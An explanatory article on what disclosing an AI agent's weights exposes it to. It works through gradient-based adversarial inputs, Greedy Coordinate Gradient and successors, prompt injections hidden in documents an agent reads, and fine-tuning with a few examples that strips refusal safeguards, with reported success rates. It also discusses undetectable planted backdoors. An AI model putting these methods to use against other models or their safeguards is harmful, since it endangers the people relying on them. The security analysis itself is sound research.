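# Disclosing an AI's weights as exposure to attack and modification

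## What disclosed weights give the recipient

Disclosing an AI model's weights means giving another party the learned numbers that determine what the model does. That party can then run the model, examine its workings and alter a copy of it. Companies disclose weights when they publish a model for download. Researchers who audit models ask for the same access so they can test them properly. Some theorists of cooperation between AI agents suggest that an agent could also let others inspect its weights to show that it will keep its word. The same access is as useful to an attacker as to an honest examiner.

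Suppose that an AI agent wants to make a deal in which the other party must deliver goods first, but that party doubts the agent will then pay. The agent controls access to its own weights, so it offers them, hoping that inspecting them will settle the doubt. If the other party accepts, it becomes the recipient and can use the weights both to check the agent and to cheat it.

### What the weights contain

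A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the sequence of operations, together determine what the network does. Activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

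A gradient is a list of numbers that show how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. In a toy network with a single weight of 3, an input of 2 gives an output of 6, and raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. Anyone who knows the weight can work that out on paper, but without it they must try two inputs and compare the outputs, then do the same for every other input in a real model, which may have thousands.

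To train a model, a developer measures how far its output is from the desired one, then uses gradients to move every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an existing model with a small set of new examples. Developers use it to install safeguards, which are trained behaviours that prevent harm, such as refusing dangerous requests. A recipient of the weights can fine-tune a copy to remove these safeguards.

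How much of this an outsider can do depends on its access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, in which an examiner can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, in which the examiner has the whole system. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which the examiner can run any analysis on the model through an interface that never releases the weights.

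| What the recipient can do | Black-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Look for weaknesses by trial and error | yes | yes | yes |
| Compute gradients | no | yes | yes |
| Read and alter activations | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tune the model | no | yes | yes |
| Copy the weights and keep them | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most for the agent and its deal, because a host can end every other activity in the table by closing the connection, but a copy keeps working after that. A recipient of the weights alone does not get the training data, code or internal test results, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access rather than white-box access.

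### Reading the weights and replacing them

An agent that offers to disclose its weights is offering only read access, which lets the recipient copy and study them. The recipient can fine-tune its copy to lie or to obey every order, but this doesn't change the original agent. To change the original, the recipient would need write access to its weights, through control of either the computer it runs on or the channel through which it receives updates.

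In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because it ran the model on its own servers. It has no way to revert copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because they run on other people's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

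Read access to an AI's weights can indirectly give an attacker something close to write access. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review from ETH Zurich, describes an attacker who takes published weights, poisons them and redistributes them under the original's name on a website that looks genuine. A user can catch this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original's, but not every user knows to do so. The agent could face a similar problem if a doctored copy with the same writing style made promises in its name and broke them. Third parties who couldn't tell the two apart would blame the agent.

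### Who the recipient is

A developer that trained an agent already holds its weights and usually has write access to them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this point about source code, which the engineers who built a system can probably see and will probably use to run simulations. An agent that offers its weights to its own developer exposes nothing new, and the offer should not impress the developer much, since the developer could have inspected them anyway.

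An agent that discloses its weights to a single outside inspector has some choice about how much to risk. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work at the developer's premises, as the more than 300 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, or through an interface that gives de facto white-box access. Either way, the inspector can study the model without taking a copy of the weights. If the inspector does take a copy, the agent depends on the inspector's honesty and computer security, because a single leak would make the weights public.

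The theory of why an agent would disclose itself mostly concerns disclosure to a rival agent. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players who meet once and cannot inspect each other's code defect. Programs that read each other's source code before choosing have other options. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the simplest, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a more flexible program, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. They show that no opponent can exploit this program by defecting while it cooperates. Because the program needs a proof before it cooperates, anyone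 who wants its cooperation has a reason to be easy to read.

In these results, the reader relies on a proof and needs no power over the program it reads. But the results assume that the reader can prove things about its opponent, which nobody can yet do for the weights of a large model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that this kind of mutual transparency "has yet to find practical applications".

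The public includes all the other recipients, and the agent cannot choose among them. Public disclosure therefore brings the largest possible number of both examiners and attackers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which offers some protection. They therefore expect the danger of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

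### No recall and no easy repair

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Hosting sites can delete the files, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider a real obstacle for casual misusers. A motivated party will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. The developer can no longer decide who uses the model or monitor what they do with it. The agent therefore remains exposed after the deal that prompted the disclosure. A recipient that is friendly at the inspection may be hostile two years later and still have the file.

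Software developers face similar exposure when they publish source code, and many think this openness makes their programs safer because enough independent reviewers will find every bug. Zingg and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for large language models, even when developers publish the training data and training code along with the weights. Their main reason is that the models are hard to repair.

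A software patch usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through app stores or automatic updates. A flawed model has no faulty line to correct. The developer can fine-tune against the flaw or try "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, but the studies that Zingg and colleagues review found both unreliable, and sometimes the training only made the flaw harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the surest fix, but it is too expensive to do every time a flaw is found. Even retraining might not be enough, because a model generates new text and can produce harmful output from harmless training data. There is also no established channel for delivering repaired weights to people who downloaded the old ones. Some of them work offline, and others have modified their copies so that the repair no longer fits.

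Self-interest does not ensure that a model gets patched either. A company running vulnerable software usually suffers from the vulnerability itself, so it wants the patch. Someone who has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its safeguards, wants to keep the unpatched version, and the people they mean to harm may never have used the model. Zingg and colleagues conclude from this that openness currently favours the attacker, but they do not settle by how much. Black-box attacks, which don't require access to the weights, already succeed often. Their review includes no experiments of its own, and they call for research to measure how much risk each published component adds.

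Unlike a company that publishes a model, an agent that discloses its weights to make a deal is itself the likely victim of an attack. If the recipient uses the weights to find an input that makes the agent sign a bad contract, the agent bears the loss, so it has a strong reason to want a repair. If it also controls the machine it runs on, it can install the repair without waiting for anyone to download it. However, the repair is as hard for the agent to make as for anyone else, and it changes the weights. Any assurance the recipient gained from its inspection applied to the old weights, so the agent must either disclose the new ones or ask the recipient to trust it on the basis of the earlier inspection.

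Inspecting the weights also gives limited assurance, because an outsider cannot confirm that they came from the training their owner describes. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its published code and compare the result with the distributed version bit by bit. But retraining a model on the same data with the same code will almost never yield the same weights, because current training processes contain randomness, and very few organisations could afford to try. Zingg and colleagues find no technical remedy that works for frontier models yet. One method lets a verifier check the training of models with about a billion weights. Another, attested training, has secure hardware sign a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. So far it has handled small models and fine-tuning, and it requires trusting the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer.

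Examining the weights directly does not show how the agent will behave in untested situations, because there is no clear link between particular numbers and particular conduct. The review cites theoretical work showing that a developer can plant a backdoor, a behaviour set off only by a secret trigger, that no examiner will detect even with white-box access. On this evidence, the weights can support some claims, such as how the agent performs on a given test, much better than the more important claim that it will behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

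The agent's counterparty examines a copy of the model and then does business with the running original, so it needs some way of knowing that the original still runs the disclosed weights. A customer of a closed model has a similar problem, since the company can serve a different model from the one it advertises, while someone who downloads a model and uses that copy knows it is the one they tested. For closed models, Zingg and colleagues mention unannounced periodic checks by selected parties as a possibility.

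### Two claims about exposure

One claim is that disclosure convinces the recipient to trust the agent because of the evidence it finds in the weights. On this view, exposure to attack is an unwelcome side effect, as when a bank shows its floor plans to a fire inspector. Disclosure would be just as convincing if there were a way to show the evidence without the exposure.

On a rival view, disclosure is convincing because it exposes the agent to attack and modification. An agent that planned to cheat would not hand over weights that could be used to defeat it, so the offer is a costly signal, an action that conveys information because a sender without the claimed trait would lose too much by taking it. If that is right, making disclosure safer makes it less convincing.

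Disclosed weights might earn the recipient's trust through their contents or through the agent's willingness to be exposed, and theft helps separate these two explanations. A thief who copies the agent's weights exposes it exactly as an invited recipient would. If trust comes from the contents, he should end up trusting the agent as much as the invited recipient does, perhaps more, since the agent had no chance to choose which weights to show him. If trust comes from the agent's willingness to be exposed, the theft gives him no evidence of its honesty. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

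No experiment has tested an agent that discloses its own weights, and developers currently decide which models to release. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access that companies can choose from, ranging from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one whose weights, data and code are freely available. Only the last three include the weights. The evidence on exposure therefore has to come from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download. This evidence applies well to gradients and fine-tuning, because the calculations are the same whoever released the weights.

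Disclosed weights give the recipient less when an agent consists of more than its weights. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents typically depend on computing power and tools that a human operator provides. They also list the keys, policies and memory an agent would have to carry to resume its work on another machine. A downloaded model has none of these. Two agents with identical weights may act quite differently if one remembers a year of dealings with the recipient and holds the password to an account. Someone who attacks or simulates the agent from its weights alone lacks that memory, and experiments on open-weight models do not measure how much difference this makes.

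## Attacks computed from the weights

An adversarial input is designed to make a model behave in a way that neither its developer nor the model itself intended. Someone who has an agent's weights can compute such inputs on a private copy and then send them to the running original. The attack doesn't change the original's weights, so the attacker needs only read access to them.

Finding an adversarial input is an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target output, chooses a numerical measure of how far the model is from producing it, and searches for the permitted change to the input that makes that measure smallest.

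### A classifier with 1,000 inputs

Suppose an agent uses a simple program to approve or reject payments. The program represents each payment as 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and approves the payment if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A dishonest invoice scores −2, so the program rejects it.

An attacker can change each of the 1,000 numbers by at most 0.1, because larger changes would attract attention. If it has the weights, it raises every number whose weight is positive and lowers every number whose weight is negative. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, so together they add 5. The score rises from −2 to 3, and the program approves the payment.

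An attacker without the weights doesn't know which way to move each number. If it picks each direction at random, about half the changes raise the score and the rest lower it, so they nearly cancel. The total shift is typically about √1,000 × 0.005, or 0.16, up or down. Reversing the decision takes a shift of 2, more than twelve times as large, which will practically never happen by chance.

If a score has the form Σwᵢxᵢ and each input can change by at most ε, the best-chosen changes shift the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, while random changes shift it by about ε × √(Σwᵢ²). When the weights are similar in size, the first shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the second grows only with its square root. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the best-chosen changes would shift the score by 500 and random changes by about 1.6.

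In this program, the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. In a neural network the gradient depends on the input, so the attacker changes the input slightly, recalculates the gradient and changes the input again.

An attacker without the weights can do better than tossing coins. If it can see the score, it can change one input number at a time and work out all 1,000 weights in 1,001 queries, then run the same attack as someone who had the weights from the start. If it sees only "approved" or "rejected", it needs more queries. Having the weights therefore saves the attacker queries, and how much that matters depends on how many queries the agent will answer and whether anybody is watching them.

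### From images to words

Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the work back to papers from 2013 and 2014, in which researchers changed images slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them. Images suit the method well because an attacker can change each pixel by a small amount. Simple gradient programs that needed little computation went on to break most of the defences that researchers proposed, far more reliably than any person could by hand.

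Text is harder to attack in this way. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of making small numerical changes. Each replacement can change the model's behaviour by a large and unpredictable amount.

The attacker usually adds a short string of tokens to the input and tries to make the model give a chosen reply, such as one that begins by agreeing to a request. The usual measure of progress is the token-forcing loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives exactly that reply:

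L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | c(x)) + log p(t₂ | c(x), t₁) + …]

Here x is the attacker's string, c(x) is the model's full input with that string in place, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen reply. Suppose the reply has two tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second given the first. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0, and the chance of the whole reply is 5%. If a different string raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33 and the chance of the reply rises to 72%.

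With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and about a million ways to replace one token in any of them. An attacker with the weights can calculate gradients once and estimate how each of those million replacements would change the loss. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a big one. The attacker therefore tests some of the promising replacements on the model, keeps the best and repeats the process.

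Andy Zou and colleagues published this procedure in 2023 as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and researchers still use it as the standard gradient attack on language models. It is slow, taking about 256,000 evaluations of the model to find one 20-token string, according to Nasr and colleagues. Its successors include methods that replace several tokens at once, and one that searches the model's internal representations of text and translates the result back into ordinary language. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes these methods as highly effective, but says they require a lot of computation and are unrealistic where the attacker cannot get gradients.

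*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a baseline that adds random tokens to the text. These random strings did much worse than strings from a search with predicted gradients in every setting where that search worked at all. So an attacker on a language model needs to search, but this baseline doesn't test whether the attacker needs gradients to search well.

### Better algorithms against the same weights

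Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks, which come from the person using the model, or indirect prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive item.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but the model processes all of it through the same mechanism. Injection works because the model may therefore follow an instruction in the email as if the user had written it.

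Meta-SecAlign is a family of models trained to ignore instructions that arrive through the channel for untrusted text. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could invent better gradient attacks than people had, and Meta-SecAlign was one of its targets.

The coding agents received 33 published attack methods, the results of each, and a script that scored any new method on a fixed computing budget. They then worked in a loop, reading the earlier results, writing a new algorithm, running it and using the outcome to plan the next one. The agents wrote only programs that search for attack text and never wrote the text themselves.

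In the part of the study most relevant to disclosure, the coding agents developed their algorithms by forcing three small models unrelated to Meta-SecAlign to output meaningless random tokens. The researchers then tested the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, where the attack had to make the model output one set word instead of doing what the user asked. The test used 50 instructions that the agents had not seen. On the 70-billion-weight version, the best new algorithms succeeded every time, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after automated tuning. On the 8-billion-weight version, the best new algorithm reached 92%.

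A second test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe so that a developer can block the unsafe ones. This time the coding agents tuned their algorithms directly against this model, using a single harmful request. On 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got the model to classify 48% as safe. Algorithms from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%.

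Forcing one word is easier than making an agent transfer money, and 50 instructions is a small sample, so the 100% does not mean that attackers can make the larger model do whatever they want. Most of the algorithms' gains came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and the coding agents did much worse when they started without the library of earlier work. But that library is public, so other attackers could use it too.

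The algorithms carried over from the small models to Meta-SecAlign, but the researchers had to compute each attack string afresh using gradients from Meta-SecAlign itself. They argue that the risk of misuse is limited because the methods are useless without the target's weights, but this does not protect an agent from someone who has received its weights.

The result also shows that exposure can increase after disclosure. Meta-SecAlign's weights didn't change between the 82% and the 100%; only the attack algorithms improved. An agent that tests itself thoroughly before disclosing its weights learns how well it resists current attacks, but not how well it will resist later ones.

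### How much the weights add

On the evidence so far, gradients help attackers much less against language models than against image classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning (in which a second model writes attacks and learns from the results), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human volunteers. They adapted each method to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

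The researchers used gradients against only one of the defences, a set of optimised instructions that developers add to a model's prompt. The gradient attack did about as well as reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the weights. They call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. One defence is too few for a comparison, but their limited use of gradients is informative, because they wanted the strongest attacks they could find and had the weights of most of the models.

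Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, compared Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a method that replaces tokens at random, checks the token-forcing loss after each replacement and keeps the best. They tested both on Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, using the same amount of computation and strings of the same length. The difference between the two was within the margin of error.

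A much larger gain came from testing a varied set of strings from throughout the search, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. This raised success on Llama 2 to about 80%. A low loss means that the model will probably start its reply in the chosen way, but it can begin by agreeing and still refuse a sentence later. The loss that the gradient attack minimizes therefore only partly matches the attacker's goal. This may explain why gradients help less with text than with images, where the loss and the goal are almost the same.

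Their random search needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Someone with the weights always has these, but an ordinary chat user sees only the reply. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need gradients, but it remains unclear how well the same search would work for someone who sees only text.

Hofer and colleagues compared Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient-based attack, with a black-box attack that sees only text. They tested both on agents that used tools to handle email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat in a simulated environment. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an unauthorised email. The black-box attack used one language model to write injections and another to score the agent's responses, then revised the most promising attempts. It clearly beat Greedy Coordinate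 Gradient across 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Hofer and colleagues attributed the gap to the gradient method being unstable when run with a reasonable amount of computing.

| Comparison | Target | Success with gradients | Success without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | A model with an optimised defensive prompt | 96% | 98% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, equal budgets | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 45% (± 5) | 42% (± 4) |
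| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent | 24.1% | 45.2% |

Human attackers did even better. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants typed injections into a web page. The participants beat all 40 challenges without needing the weights. On a subset where the team also ran its automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. But this compares hundreds of motivated people with one program, and the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it worked, which most outsiders can't.

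The table compares algorithms, and an attacker who has an agent's weights can use all of them. The attacker can run the black-box search on its own copy, or have people try to attack the copy, and add gradients when they help. White-box access can only add to an attacker's options, so the table does not show that an agent is safer once an attacker has its weights. How much the access adds is an open question.

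Tests on Meta-SecAlign suggest that a determined attacker could gain little in success rate from having the weights. The new gradient algorithms in *Claudini* reached a 100% success rate on the larger model, but Nasr and colleagues had already reached 96% on Meta-SecAlign with a search that does not use gradients. Their task was also harder, since the agent had to carry out specific actions with its tools. The tests are too different to compare the two figures directly.

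Zingg and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones, and they expect openness to make attacks more successful or reduce the resources they require. Newer comparisons support the second expectation more than the first. The *Claudini* results suggest that gradient methods may still come to outperform black-box ones. But black-box attacks already work so well on supposedly robust language models that it is hard to argue today that disclosing the weights is what makes these models vulnerable.

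### Attacks on models nobody disclosed

An attacker without an agent's weights may still be able to compute an attack on an open-weight model and use it against the agent, if the two share a weakness. If this always worked, an agent would lose little by disclosing its weights, because its rivals could already attack it this way.

Nurlanov and colleagues optimised strings against several open models together and then tested them on closed systems. The strings succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo in 82.9% of cases, Gemini Pro in 51.2% and GPT-4 Turbo in 22.0%. Making the set of open models more varied, by adding one with a different vocabulary, had raised the figure for GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. Shorter strings also transferred better than longer ones, which seemed to exploit quirks of the model they came from.

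The closed models in that test date from 2023 and 2024. Hofer and colleagues tried injections developed on small open models against the more recent GPT-5, and the injections did not transfer. Their black-box attack, which ran directly against GPT-5 and learned from its responses, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and in 30% of cases when the attacker had four independent tries.

Disclosing a capable agent's weights removes some protection if those weights are unusual, because a rival who could previously practise attacks only on small open models can now practise on the agent itself. The loss is smaller if the agent runs on a published model, with or without light further training, because attackers already have the same or similar weights.

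Attacks computed on an agent's weights should work on every instance that runs the same weights. If a company deploys one model as ten thousand agents and one of them discloses its weights to close a deal, it also exposes the other 9,999 to these attacks, though their owners had no say in the deal and get nothing from it.

### What the agent loses

The clearest loss is that the attacker can practise unseen. Someone attacking a hosted agent has to send it every attempt, and the operator can log, limit or block them. If the agent answered 100 messages a day from each customer, one customer would need about seven years to run the 256,000 evaluations used to make a single attack string with gradients. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run them on their own hardware and send the original agent only the finished attack, a single time.

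Black-box methods lose less from such limits because they need fewer attempts. Hofer and colleagues say the one they used takes fewer queries than gradient attacks. Even so, a black-box attacker's failed attempts reach the target, while a recipient of the weights can fail on its own copy first. The success rates in the table don't capture this difference. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was. An agent deciding whether to disclose the weights would want to know how often an attacker succeeds, with and without a copy to practise on, within the few attempts it can make before somebody notices.

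A recipient of the weights still lacks the agent's memory and instructions, and it can't know what task the agent will be doing when the attack arrives. But Hofer and colleagues optimised single injections over a set of sample tasks, without knowing which task the user would set, and found that these worked at least as well as injections made for a particular task. They also stayed effective on unseen tasks and in other domains. This is partly because the agent's context already contains what the attack needs, such as the available tools and how to call them, so the injected text only has to steer the agent into using them. However, the attackers in the study knew the agent's tools and prompt format, which a recipient who has only the weights would have to guess or learn some other way.

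Keeping part of the system private also gives limited protection. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and raises an alarm if the same suspicious actions appear in both runs. Their search got past this defence 76% of the time without information about the hidden check and 95% of the time with information about how the defence worked. On these figures, an agent that discloses its weights would gain some protection by hiding such a safeguard, but most attacks would still succeed.

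Disclosing an agent's weights can also put others at risk through prompt injection. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small firm and discloses its weights to a seller to show that it pays its debts. The seller computes a passage of text that makes its copy of the agent approve a second payment, and hides the passage in the delivery note. The agent has to read the note to do its job. It pays twice, and the firm bears the loss, though it may never have agreed to the disclosure.

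Other people can exploit the same weakness, including against the seller. If the weights leak, a competitor might use them to make the agent cancel its order or refuse to pay. An honest seller who tests the copy and finds that a hidden sentence can redirect it has a reason against the deal, even if the agent fully intends to pay, because someone else's text could override that intention.

A seller who finds no such sentence has learned less. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most an evaluator can report is that it tried hard to break the defence and failed. That report is stronger evidence when the inspector has the weights, because it can then try every kind of attack for as long as it likes. But the agent has to give the inspector the means to attack it, and can't be sure the inspector will disclose any weakness it finds. The recipient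 could also train an opponent against the fixed copy, so that the opponent learns the agent's habits over a whole negotiation and not just its responses to single inputs.

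## Removing safeguards by further training

A recipient of a model's weights can train its copy further until the safeguards are gone. Ordinary requests then work, whereas someone who attacks a model with adversarial inputs leaves the model unchanged and has to search for words that get past its safeguards.

### How safeguards get into a model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it general knowledge, including about poisons, fraud and malware. They then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations and on human judgements of its replies, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The second stage doesn't delete what the model learned in the first. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as a form of routing,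 in which the model already recognises a harmful request and the training connects that recognition to a refusal.

A recipient who fine-tunes a copy uses the same kind of procedure as the developer did in the second stage. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as finding the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

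Here θ stands for the existing weights. Each training example i consists of standing instructions sᵢ, a user's request uᵢ and the reply aᵢ that the trainer wants. The training installs a safeguard if the replies refuse harmful requests and removes one if they answer such requests helpfully.

Each term in the sum is a token-forcing loss, as in gradient attacks. But someone attacking the original running model can change only the words they send to it, while a recipient of the weights can keep the words fixed and change the weights of their copy. Changing the weights is much easier because weights, like the pixels of an image, can change by tiny amounts.

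A toy example shows how small the changes to the weights can be. Suppose a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it, and let s be its score for complying minus its score for refusing. The probability of complying is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). After safety training, s is −4.6, so the model complies about 1% of the time. To make it comply 90% of the time, the trainer must raise s by 6.8, to 2.2. If s is the sum of 1,000 weights, raising each one by 0.0068 is enough.

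The same sum may explain why a few examples can undo a general safeguard. If the model's responses to other harmful requests depend on the same 1,000 weights, the scores for those responses shift too, even though the trainer never used those requests. A real model has no single number like s, but experiments on real models show the same pattern.

### Ten examples, or a hundred harmless ones

Qi and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers, and a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of replies that GPT-4 put in the most harmful of five grades. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised this share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, ten examples raised it from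 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to install the safeguards.

The same study found that a trainer can damage safeguards without meaning to. After one pass of training on a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

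Guo and colleagues found much greater damage in two newer models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They tested each model as published and in two versions that they had given extra safety training. The models gave unsafe replies to between 0% and 7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to between 60% and 86% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The training settings may account for part of the difference from the 2023 results, since Qi and colleagues had found that more aggressive settings did more damage. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, the rate was between 0.1% and 24.5% after 100 examples and between 9% and 59% after 5,000.

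Researchers disagree about why further training on harmless examples weakens a model's safeguards. One explanation is that a few of the examples pull the weights in a direction that opposes safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 harmless examples that pulled against safety the least. In most comparisons, these did less damage than 100 examples chosen at random, but they still left every version of Llama 3.1 giving unsafe replies more than half the time. Examples that pull against safety can therefore make the damage worse, but they aren't needed to cause it.

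Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. In their account, a safeguard depends on a small number of directions in the space of possible weight changes. Moving along these directions quickly alters the model's refusals, while moving in any other direction barely affects them. This alone would suggest that harmless training is safe. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random step would put only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into any 100 chosen directions.

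But training steps are not random. Springer and colleagues show that even if training starts with no movement in the sensitive directions, the shape of the training objective can bend the model's path towards them. The effect is like a constant sideways acceleration γ, which moves the model a distance of ½γt² in time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ measures how sharply the safeguard responds to movement. Doubling the training time multiplies this quantity by 16. The derivation assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its developer intended, which no real model does, although they say that their main results hold under weaker conditions. The theory explains why safeguards might fail suddenly, but it doesn't predict how many training examples a particular model can withstand.

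Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning overrode the safeguard without erasing it. They compared a safety-trained model before and after harmless fine-tuning by translating its activations at each layer into likely next words. The fine-tuned model's tendency to refuse still grew through the middle and late layers, but its tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger. The safeguard was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. Making each reply begin with an apology, with no change to the weights, cut unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama 3.1, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

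They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing over complying. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The first word of a reply depends almost entirely on the final layer's activations at that point, so the copying would probably have restored the preference wherever in the network the change began.

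A recipient who adapts its copy for an honest purpose can check the safeguards afterwards and repair them with little effort, but one who doesn't check may run an unsafe model without knowing it.

### Measurements on larger and newer models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, examines how the problem changes with model size. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They used multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons to measure each model's knowledge, and a separate set of openly dangerous requests to measure its willingness to help.

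The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the fine-tuned ones with up to 95%. Fine-tuning hardly changed their scores on the knowledge questions, which suggests that the safeguards had restricted the models' answers without reducing their knowledge.

The team estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its accuracy on the knowledge questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the questions correctly and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 95% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 5% with them, the small model's estimates would be 0.52 and 0.03, and the large model's would be 0.81 and 0.04. The safety gap, the difference between a model's two estimates, would be 0.49 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. The measured gap also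 widened with size in both families, because larger models know more and removing safeguards exposes that knowledge.

The estimate is rough. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the figure for small models includes some luck. The knowledge questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. They also acknowledge that two model families are too few to show that the pattern is general.

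In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more attempts, running nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. Eight of the attacks retrain the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs. For each attack on each model, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

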